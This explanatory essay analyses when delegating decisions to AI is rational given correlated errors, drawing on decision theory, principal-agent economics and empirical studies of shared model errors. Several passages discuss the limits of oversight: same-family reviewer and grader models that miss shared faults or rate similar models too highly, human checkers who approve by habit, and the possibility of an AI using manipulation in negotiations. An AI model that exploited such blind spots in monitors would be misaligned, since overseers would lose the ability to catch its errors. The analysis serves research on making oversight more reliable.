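# When it is rational to delegate decisions to an AI whose errors are correlated

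## Delegation as a decision, and what correlated errors are

Delegation to an AI means letting an AI system make and carry out a class of decisions without a person deciding each case. A bank delegates in this sense if it lets a model approve small loans, but not, at least formally, if its loan officers read the model's suggestion and then decide. The person or organisation that decides whether to delegate is the principal, a term from economics for whoever gives work to an agent.

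Economists have long studied what goes wrong when people delegate to someone whose goals differ from their own. Delegating to AI is unusual because banks, hospitals and software firms rely on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that serve as the base for many different products. If a thousand banks each hire a loan officer, the officers will have different bad habits, but if the banks all use one model, they share its defects. A single defect can then make all of them wrong in the same week, even though each bank made its own, perhaps sensible, choice. Whether delegation is still rational under those conditions depends on which harms are counted, and the usual method leaves out the harm from shared defects.

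*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into parts. Delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, so the principal has to weigh the risk beforehand and monitor performance afterwards. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice to delegate as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. The principal usually commits before she knows which cases will come up, so she has to compare the average outcome if she decides with the average outcome if the AI does. She does not need an agent that wants exactly what she wants. People hand their savings to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's skill more than makes up for the fees. Herrmann and colleagues show that trusting an agent with any decision whatever is much harder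 to justify than trusting it with one class of decisions, such as small loans.

### The expected-cost rule

The simplest version of that comparison needs an error rate, a loss and a running cost. The error rate is the share of delegated decisions that turn out wrong by the principal's own standard. That standard covers more than accuracy. Misreading an applicant's income is a mistake about facts, while turning down loans out of more caution than the bank wants is a difference in aims, and both count as errors. The loss is what one wrong decision costs the principal. The running cost is everything else: the subscription, the computing, the hours that staff spend on monitoring. The rule is then:

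Delegating a decision to an AI is rational when the error rate times the loss per error, plus the running cost, is lower for the AI than for a human.

Suppose people get 3% of decisions wrong, the AI gets 1% wrong, and an error costs $100,000. Human errors then cost an average of $3,000 per decision and AI errors $1,000, so the rule favours the AI even if it costs up to $2,000 more per decision to run. Monitoring can cost that much. Tomašev and colleagues expect rigorous checking of high-stakes work to be expensive, possibly enough to make a person the cheaper choice.

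The rule is useful because it compares the AI with the people it would replace, who also make mistakes, and because it requires only averages, which a firm may be able to estimate from its own records. But it doesn't account for when the errors happen or who else is making them.

### What correlation between errors means

Give each decision an error indicator, a number that is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *p* be the chance that any one decision is wrong and *p*₂ the chance that two particular decisions are both wrong. If the errors are independent, *p*₂ is just *p* × *p*. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, who were interested in borrowers that go bust together, write the correlation of two such indicators as:

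> correlation = (*p*₂ − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²)

The top of the fraction is the rate of joint errors minus the rate expected by chance. The bottom is the largest value this difference can take, which occurs when the two decisions' errors always coincide. So the correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. It is negative when they coincide less often than expected by chance. With an error rate of 1%, two decisions are both wrong once in 10,000 times at correlation 0, about once in 200 at 0.5, and once in 100 at 1.

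Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than their separate rates would produce by chance. Agreement alone doesn't show this, since two very good models agree most of the time simply because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often models pick the same answer when both are wrong.

### Users, repeated decisions and checkers

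People worry most about correlated errors among users of the same model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a mild case, in which only some users noticed worse answers and those answers were far from uniformly wrong. After a month of complaints, the company traced the problem to three changes: a different default amount of reasoning, a caching optimisation that dropped earlier reasoning, and an instruction meant to make answers less wordy. The changes affected the coding tool Claude Code, a kit for building agents and the office product Cowork, but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models directly. A shared fault, meaning one defect that makes many users wrong at the same time, can therefore lie in the settings around a trained model rather than in the model itself, so two firms using the same model can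 have different exposure.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a more severe version, "cognitive monoculture", in their list of threats to a world of AI agents. Dependence on a few foundation models, or on a few recipes for safety training, could create a single point of failure. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately, but when everyone uses it, society can end up worse off than with noisier independent judgements. Choosing a different supplier gives only partial protection, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlate at 0.74 to 0.82.

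Errors can also be correlated over time, between one user's successive decisions. The textbook model treats steps as independent, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 69 steps without an error slightly less than half the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from that figure and collects evidence that the model doesn't fit real agents once something has gone wrong. Edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the old model GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap could be due to hard tasks, where repeated failures are likely anyway. Repeated runs that allow for differences between models and tasks provide better evidence. In those runs, one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a rise of 22.7 percentage points in the chance that the next call departed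 too.

A weakness can also recur across tasks. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), on AI agents for education in Vietnam, reports 142 failures in a run of 500 tasks. Of these, 115 resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent tried to learn from its failures in between. Two failures counted as similar if their written diagnoses scored above a similarity threshold, so the count shows a recurring weakness but is not a correlation in the formula's sense.

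*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also concludes that errors correlate positively across steps, because reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would allow. It then infers that correlation makes long tasks exponentially more likely to fail. That inference looks wrong, because at a fixed error rate per step, positive correlation tends to bunch the errors into fewer runs and leave more runs clean. In the extreme case, an agent with a 1% error rate gets either every step of a run right or every step wrong. It completes 99% of its 69-step runs without an error, compared with about half if its errors were independent. If long tasks fail more often than independence predicts, the likelier explanation is that the error rate rises as the run goes on. Correlation does make the bad runs very bad, so a principal may see months of clean work and then a long string of decisions that are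 all wrong in the same way.

The AI's errors can also be correlated with those of whoever checks it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes this problem in code review. If the reviewing model comes from the same family as the model that wrote the code, and has no separate statement of what the code should do, the chance that both miss a fault approaches the chance that a single model misses it. For example, two models that each miss 1% of faults would both miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, both would miss about one in 200, so adding the reviewer would only halve the misses.

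Kim and colleagues found the effect in models that grade other models' answers. When a grader shared a model's wrong answer, it marked that answer correct. Graders therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. This is a problem for the expected-cost rule even without considering disasters, because a firm that uses a similar AI to judge its own AI may underestimate the error rate.

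Human checkers are not automatically independent either. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many approval requests end up approving by habit, and a person who approves by habit passes on whatever errors the AI makes. Software engineers had a related problem decades ago when they asked separate teams to write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* builds on a 1985 result by Eckhardt and Lee that independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the paper's model, using deliberately different development methods reduces joint failures. Layered safeguards for AI also depend on the layers failing under different conditions, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across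 Language Models* (2026) points out.

### The 1,000-firm example

A hypothetical case shows how correlation between users' errors affects the expected-cost rule. In each round, 1,000 firms make one decision each, and an error costs the firm that makes it $100,000. People err in 3% of cases, independently of one another, and the AI errs in 1%. All the firms that delegate use the same AI, and running costs are the same for people and AI, so only the errors matter.

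In version A, the AI's errors are independent from firm to firm. In version B, each round has a 0.5% chance of a shared fault that makes all 1,000 firms wrong. In every other round, each firm errs independently at a rate of 0.5025%, so the overall error rate is still 1%.

| | People | AI, version A | AI, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Average errors per round | 30 | 10 | 10 |
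| Standard deviation of errors per round | 5.4 | 3.1 | 70 |
| Correlation between two firms' errors | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a second firm is wrong, given that one is | 3% | 1% | 50% |
| Expected cost per firm per round | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The averages of A and B agree because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts move together. The standard deviation, a measure of how far rounds typically stray from the average, behaves differently. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give its square, the variance, for *N* decisions with error rate *p* and correlation *ρ*:

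> variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*

In version A the correlation is zero, so the variance is just the first term, 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, and the standard deviation is 3.1. In version B, two given firms are both wrong with probability 0.5025%, nearly all of it from the shared fault. Frey and McNeil's formula gives a correlation of just under 0.5, which makes the second term about 4,920 and the standard deviation 70. The second term grows with the number of pairs of firms, so even a small correlation can make it much larger than the first. A correlation of only 0.01 would more than triple the standard deviation, from 3.1 to 10.4.

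An ordinary round of version B has about 5 errors, which is better than version A. On average, one round in 200 has 1,000 errors and costs the firms $100 million in total. The summary "10 errors, give or take 70" therefore doesn't describe any actual round of version B. The rare rounds account for half of its expected cost.

Credit risk modellers would recognise version B as a mixture model, in which a common factor sets the error rate for the round and the firms then err independently at that rate. Frey and McNeil argue that how a model links defaults matters at least as much for a lender's total loss as the default rates of the individual borrowers. Even the average error rate and the correlation together don't determine how often rounds with very many errors occur. If each round's error rate came from a smooth curve, the beta distribution that Hisakado and colleagues study, with the same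 average and correlation as in version B, rounds with 900 or more errors would occur roughly once in a thousand rounds instead of once in 200.

In both versions, a single firm loses $100,000 with probability 1% and otherwise loses nothing. Since the probability of each outcome is the same, and not only the average loss, even a very cautious firm has no reason to prefer A. This holds as long as the firm cares only about its own errors and an error costs the same however many other firms make it. The expected-cost rule recommends delegation in both versions, because the expected cost is $1,000 with delegation and $3,000 without it.

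The two versions differ for an insurer that covers all 1,000 firms. It expects to pay $1 million a round in either one, but in version B it must be able to find $100 million at once, which independent human errors would almost never require. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst x% of cases, would distinguish the two versions for this insurer, while the plain average does not. Decision theory, insurance and systemic-risk analysis, which studies how failures spread or coincide until a whole system stops working normally, differ in how they approach the question of whether the expected-cost rule is defective or a firm is entitled to leave the $100 million round for somebody else to worry about.

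## When another's judgement should replace one's own

The expected-cost rule assumes that the principal knows the error rates. In practice, a bank deciding whether to hand its loan approvals to an AI doesn't know what the AI will decide, and has only opinions about how good those decisions will be. Philosophers study a version of this problem called deference. They ask what someone has to believe about an expert before it makes sense to rely on the expert's opinions instead of her own.

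*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why a principal can't always copy an expert's opinions, such as that rain is 70% likely. Copying fails if the expert is modest, meaning unsure whether their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Once the principal learns a modest expert's opinions, she knows something the expert is unsure of, so she can't consistently copy all of them. A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would hold if the expert knew this too, but that rule also permits deference to experts who are always wrong. In one of the paper's examples, there are two possible states of the world, and the expert puts 80% on whichever is false. The rule allows the principal to defer to this expert, although she would lose every bet the expert placed for her.

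### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. In their proposal, deferring to an expert means being willing to give it power of attorney: whatever the decision, the principal expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing herself. They prove that this willingness is equivalent to a condition on her beliefs, which they call total trust:

Whatever the quantity and whatever the threshold, once the principal learns that the expert's estimate of the quantity reaches the threshold, her own estimate reaches it too.

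One half of the proof shows that a principal without total trust wouldn't delegate every decision. Suppose total trust fails for loan profits, because when the AI expects a loan to earn at least $1,000, the principal expects it to earn only $900. If the choice is between making the loan and taking a sure payment just short of $1,000, the AI will make the loan whenever it expects $1,000 or more. The principal expects only $900 in those cases, so she would do better to take the sure payment every time and wouldn't delegate this decision. The other half, that a principal with total trust would delegate every decision, is harder to prove.

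The condition covers quantities because trusting the expert's probabilities isn't enough to justify letting it decide. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible states in which the principal trusts the expert on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones, but still shouldn't delegate the decision. The bet pays 29 in one state and loses 3 or 13 in the other two. The expert expects to gain whatever its opinions turn out to be, so it takes the bet, but the principal expects to lose 0.26. So an AI could in principle pass every test of its probabilities and still be the wrong decision-maker for loans whose gains and losses differ greatly in size.

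Herrmann and colleagues illustrate total trust with only two states, *a* and *b*. The principal thinks each is 50% likely. She has to bet on one of them, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong, so either bet is worth 0 to her on average. The AI's beliefs depend on which state is the true one:

| | If *a* is true | If *b* is true |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for *a* | 80% | 10% |
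| AI's expected payoff from betting on *a* | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| AI's expected payoff from betting on *b* | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| AI's choice | bet on *a* | bet on *b* |
| What the principal receives | 1 | 1 |

The principal can't see the AI's probabilities in advance, but she knows that it will pick the winning bet in either state. Delegating is therefore worth 1 to her, and deciding herself is worth 0. To check total trust for the bet on *a*, suppose she learns that the AI expects this bet to pay at least 0.6. That happens only if *a* is true, so she would then expect the bet to pay 1, which is above 0.6 as required. Total trust also holds for every other quantity, because the AI's beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both states. But she wouldn't adopt the AI's probabilities, because learning that it gave *a* 80% would make her certain of *a*.

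Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal totally trusts an expert about a single quantity exactly when she expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A better expected score on one popular measure isn't enough. The result applies to a single quantity, and most trust is limited in that way. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not, in the paper's example, about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

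### Different aims and different decisions

So far the AI has chosen according to the principal's own payoffs. Herrmann and colleagues also let it have different values, and let the principal be unsure what they are. She can then be willing to delegate every decision only under very strict conditions. If she learned exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI would have to share every strict preference she then had between acts, and the two could not rank any pair of events in opposite orders of likelihood.

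The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that the principal should keep. Suppose that, if the AI had certain beliefs and values, it would approve a loan that she would then want to refuse. The proof offers her a choice between approving and refusing the loan, but makes the outcomes differ only if the AI has those beliefs and values. Delegating this choice makes her worse off in that case and makes no difference otherwise.

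The argument depends on the strong assumption that such made-to-order acts are available. No bank offers its AI the option "approve this loan if you turn out to be greedy, otherwise do something else". The theorem also assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, which the AI in the two-state example is not. The theorem gives a good reason not to delegate every conceivable decision, but the bank would delegate only a list of small loans.

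Herrmann and colleagues illustrate limited delegation with a bet on rain, scaled up here to $100. Someone will offer the principal a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes these estimates are far too cautious, and that rain is certain if the AI's estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. The AI's goals match hers, so it buys whenever the price is below its own estimate of the ticket's value.

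| Price | Expected gain if she decides | Expected gain if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20 (buys) | $20 (always buys) |
| $45 | $5 (buys) | $27.50 (buys only if it will rain) |
| $55 | $0 (declines) | $22.50 (buys only if it will rain) |
| $70 | $0 (declines) | $0 (never buys) |

Delegation helps only at prices between $40 and $60, and at other prices it makes no difference. If all prices from $0 to $100 are equally likely, she gains $12.50 on average by deciding herself and $17 by delegating, compared with $25 if she knew the weather. She still disagrees with some of the AI's choices. At $90, if she learned that the AI had given rain a 60% chance, she would want the ticket and the AI would refuse it. That doesn't count against delegating, since without the AI's estimate she would have refused it too. The LessWrong post *local trust* similarly argues that it can be rational to let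 an overconfident forecaster decide without adopting her probabilities.

In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the delegate's aims also differ from the principal's. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Her delegate Bob learns one of the two values that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what she wants, delegating would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob overvalues the contents by 4 or undervalues them by 3, with equal probability, which lowers her average to 1.92, so she should keep the decision. If Bob were off by only half a unit either way, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned delegate. An AI's aims can therefore differ from the principal's without affecting any of the decisions she delegates to it.

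The AI may also face different decisions from those the principal would face, which Herrmann and colleagues call a difference in reach. In their example, Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open five. Both have the same beliefs and aims, and both open a box if its average value is not negative. Alice's boxes are worth 2, 0 and 0 to her, the last because she leaves it shut, so she makes 0.67 per box. Bob has the same three boxes and two more worth 2.5 and 5, so he makes 1.9 per box even though his judgement is no better than hers. Alice could pay him up to 1.23 per box and still gain by delegating.

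An AI's reach can also harm the principal. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI might have manipulation techniques that a person lacks, or enter high-stakes automated negotiations. The expected-cost rule leaves out this possibility because it assumes that an error costs the same whether a person or an AI makes it. In the earlier example, each error cost $100,000, and the AI's lower error rate made delegation clearly better. If delegation led the bank into larger deals in which an error costs $400,000, the AI's errors would cost $4,000 per decision on average, compared with $3,000 for people handling the original deals. The bank should then delegate only if the larger deals earn enough extra to cover the difference.

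### Who should have the final say

Philosophers usually take the expert's knowledge as given. Economists have been more interested in where it comes from, since people have to work to become informed and may not bother if somebody else will decide.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who hasn't studied a proposal usually approves it, so her subordinate has real authority even though she could overrule him. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that chooses which options managers see, and how to frame them, can gain real authority even though the managers still sign off. A bank whose loan officers approve whatever the model suggests hasn't formally delegated anything, but it is about as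 exposed to the model's errors as a bank that has.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and her subordinate each put effort into finding out what several projects would pay. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* to her, where α is at most 1 and measures how well his choice suits her. If she gives him the right to decide, he works harder because she can no longer overrule him, and she works less because becoming informed is worth less to her. Let *e* be the chance that he is informed. While she holds the right to decide, the marginal value to her of becoming informed is (1 − α*e*)*B*, since she can improve on his proposal. After she delegates, it is (1 − *e*)*B*, since what she learns is useful only when he knows nothing. With α at 0.8 and *e* at one half, the value falls from 0.6*B* to 0.5*B*, and it falls further as his effort rises.

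People who work with an AI need to be motivated in this way, even though the AI doesn't. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a principal who has both an AI and a human worker. With probability *E*, the AI can identify the principal's favourite project, and it then picks that project. The worker has his own favourite and must make an effort to find it. Whoever has the final say uses the other's suggestion if their own search finds nothing.

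Suppose *E* is 0.5. The principal's favourite project is worth 1 to her and the worker's is worth 0.8. The worker values her favourite half as much as his own. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, he finds the answer 75% of the time if he has the final say and 50% of the time if the AI has it. The principal's expected payoffs are:

> worker decides: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725
>
> AI decides: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70

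If the worker kept up his effort, letting the AI decide would yield 0.80 and clearly be the better choice. It is the worse choice because he makes less effort, which Athey and colleagues describe as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

Having no AI would also give the principal 0.80 here, because the worker would have nothing to fall back on and would always find the answer. If the AI has the final say, it must find the answer 75% of the time for the principal to do as well as she would without it. These figures depend on a convenient cost curve and leave out the worker's own cost of effort, so I wouldn't apply them to a real firm. More generally, the principal always prefers a better AI if the worker's interests are far enough from hers, or if his effort doesn't respond too strongly to the AI's quality. Otherwise she may prefer a less reliable AI, or even one whose choices the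 worker dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them.

When an AI's errors are correlated, the worry is that workers will stop investigating for themselves. Their investigations are a source of judgement that doesn't depend on the AI, and they have least reason to investigate when the AI is usually right.

Someone who takes the AI's advice but makes the decision themselves can still choose worse than they would have without it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who receives free AI advice and then decides how much further information to pay for. They measure only the quality of the final decision, not what the information cost. Advice can't make the decision worse on average if there are only two possible states, because it can only move the person's belief towards one or the other, but it can if there are three. In their medical example, a treatment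 is very good for severe cases, mildly good for low-risk cases and harmful for a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip tests that she would otherwise have ordered and that would have led to better treatment.

People can also misjudge how much an AI's advice adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own even though the two overlap. Depending on the overlap and the AI's ability, the best decisions may come from the person alone, the AI alone or the two together.

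An older argument supports giving up the decision entirely. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating to a better-informed agent with asking him for a report, and finds that the principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain the intuition that an agent who wants to influence her decision distorts his report, and this distortion harms her more than the bias in the choices he would make himself.

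In a laboratory experiment on limited delegation, managers could ask an informed worker for a message or let him choose among one, two or three projects. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of a conflict of interest is below 30%, two if it is between 30% and about 48%, and one above that. Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as interests diverged. But many kept the decision, and whether they did so was not clearly related to the chance of conflict. They lost less by keeping it than theory suggests, because workers mostly told the truth except when interests actually conflicted.

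I doubt that Dessein's argument against the veto carries over well to AI. It assumes an agent who knows more than the principal and wants something slightly different. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that asking for a report can be better than delegating when the agent is not fully informed, or when the principal can't tell how far the agent's interests differ from her own. Both conditions are normal with AI. If a model is wrong because of a shared fault, overruling it loses no private knowledge, so a veto is useful provided somebody is still checking.

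### What the models assume

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both the principal and the AI maximise expected utility, so each chooses the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome by its own values. They acknowledge that this rarely holds, especially for neural networks, which may have inconsistent preferences. They defend the assumption as a standard for rational choice and as a simplification that makes the problem easier than it really is. If delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even with a transparent, consistent AI, delegating to an opaque one won't be easier.

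This defence works for their negative result. The case for limited delegation requires less of the AI, whose choices need not be consistent, because the principal can calculate the expected payoff of any predictable pattern of choices. But it requires more of the principal, who must have reasonable probabilities for what the AI will do and be willing to decide by expected payoff, even when there is a small chance of ruin.

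Those probabilities are often inaccurate. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make economic choices, such as how much of a sum to gamble or give away. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's. Participants also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI did no better. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the gap may be different for newer ones, but He and colleagues think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto AI.

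People who overestimate an AI's alignment delegate too much, and a better AI can then leave them worse off. Suppose a user can take a default action with an average loss of 1, or delegate to an AI whose loss is the square of its bias, and that investigating the problem herself isn't worthwhile. She believes the bias is half its true size. If the true bias is 2.1, she expects a loss of 1.10 from delegating and sensibly takes the default. If developers reduce the bias to 1.9, she expects a loss of 0.90 and delegates, but her actual loss is 3.61. If many users underestimate the same AI's bias, they may all make this mistake together, making their decisions to delegate correlated, as well as the AI's errors.

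A principal can improve her estimates by trying the AI out. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she treat each decision as an experiment, either delegating it or making it herself, and learn from the result. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly proposes adjusting the AI's authority as evidence accumulates. Fudenberg and Liang have also studied delegation when alignment is unknown. Trial and error suits small, repeated decisions such as minor loans, but Herrmann and colleagues concede that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It would also be slow to reveal the shared fault in version B of the 1,000-firm example, which occurs once in 200 rounds on average. A firm that tried the AI for 50 rounds would have a 78% chance of never seeing the fault.

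### Other users of the same AI

None of these models includes other principals whose delegate makes the same errors at the same time. Aghion and Tirole consider several principals with one subordinate, but they study how much effort each principal puts into becoming informed. If several owners share the benefit of intervening, each has less reason to become informed. The same might be true of 1,000 firms that use the same model, since each would benefit from a test that another firm paid for. But even if every firm tested the model carefully, their losses could still be correlated.

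Total trust doesn't capture the problem either, because it compares the principal's own expected payoffs, which are the same in versions A and B of the 1,000-firm example. The mathematics could represent the difference between the versions, since a state of the world can include what happens to the other 999 firms and a firm's payoff can depend on it. But the theorems don't determine whether a firm's payoff should depend on what happens to the others.

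## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Version B of the 1,000-firm example assumes that firms' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Researchers usually measure how far real models share errors by giving many models the same test and comparing their wrong answers. The results help a firm judge what it would gain by choosing a different model from other firms. They are less informative about firms that all use the same model on different cases, and the best evidence for that situation comes from incidents.

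### Measuring shared error

Raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, depends heavily on their accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

Suppose two pairs of models take a test of 300 questions, each with four options:

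| | Accurate pair, independent errors | Weaker pair, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Both right | 243 | 150 |
| Only one right | 54 | 60 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 90 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 80% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 100% |
| Correlation of errors | 0 | 0.58 |
| Agreement adjusted for accuracy | 0 | 0.66 |

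Raw agreement is almost the same for the two pairs, even though the accurate models are both wrong on the same question no more often than expected by chance, while the weaker models are both wrong on 90 questions, compared with 48 expected by chance. The other three measures all distinguish the pairs. The correlation does so by comparing the number of joint errors with the number expected by chance. When a question has three wrong options, two models that both get it wrong will pick the same option a third of the time by chance.

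The adjusted measure comes from Goel and colleagues, who call it CAPA:

> adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the weaker pair, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 for both being right, plus 0.4 × 0.4 × ⅓ for both making the same mistake, or 41%. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose differently.

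The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong, and on a yes-or-no question it is always 100%. Correlation doesn't account for which wrong answer each model gave. For a bank approving loans, correlation is more useful because each decision has only one possible wrong answer.

### Tests of different models

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

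Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard, after allowing for other differences. On Helm, agreement was also 5 or 6 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher.

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which test-writers try hard to avoid. If 70% of wrong answers fall on one tempting option and 15% on each of the others, two models that have nothing else in common will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. Much of the agreement on Helm could therefore come from tempting options. Those answers would still be shared mistakes, but people might make them too.

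Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the gap doesn't measure how many were wrongly rejected.

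*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) found less exclusion in tests of 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but people were rarely turned down with no recourse anywhere. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions more varied, so two firms that write their own instructions for the same model may make somewhat different errors.

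More recent models still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses, asking which response in each pair was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. Three judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as 1.4 judges with unrelated errors.

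Models whose errors are more correlated can still make fewer joint errors if they are more accurate. The five older open-weight models in the same study averaged a correlation of 0.20 and an accuracy of 66%. From those averages, two of them would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs, compared with about 5% for two of the newer models. But the newer models are worse at catching each other's mistakes, because when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the older ones.

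Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*:

> chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a bank's AI has a 5% error rate and the bank wants a second model to check it. A checker with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first model's, would let through errors in 2.2% of decisions. A less similar checker, with a correlation of 0.2 but an error rate of 20%, would let through 2.7%, so the bank would do better with the more similar one.

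Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a model from another family helped little in practice. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

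Voting among many models has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the errors had been independent, even models with 70% accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer didn't always win the vote.

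Choosing models for their diversity can help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* reports that groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten of its benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test, these groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because more votes ended without an answer. That could be worthwhile for a bank that can pass undecided cases to a person.

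### Hard questions or shared weaknesses

Two models can fail together because they share a weakness or because the question is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then looked for correlation that these could not explain. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models the remaining correlation was slightly negative.

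This doesn't settle the matter, because the estimated correlation depends on which models are included. In their next experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, and the models seemed almost unrelated, although they probably have much in common. The method measures a question's difficulty by how many models fail it, so it counts a weakness shared by similar models as difficulty in the question. If it were applied only to a thousand copies of one model, they would appear to share no weakness. Adding more varied models to the analysis raised the estimated correlation among the OpenAI models.

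Hossain and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the older open-weight models to measure difficulty. The correlation between the newer models' errors barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. But the older models' errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with the newer models' errors, so different questions are evidently hard for the two groups. The result is therefore only weak evidence of a shared weakness.

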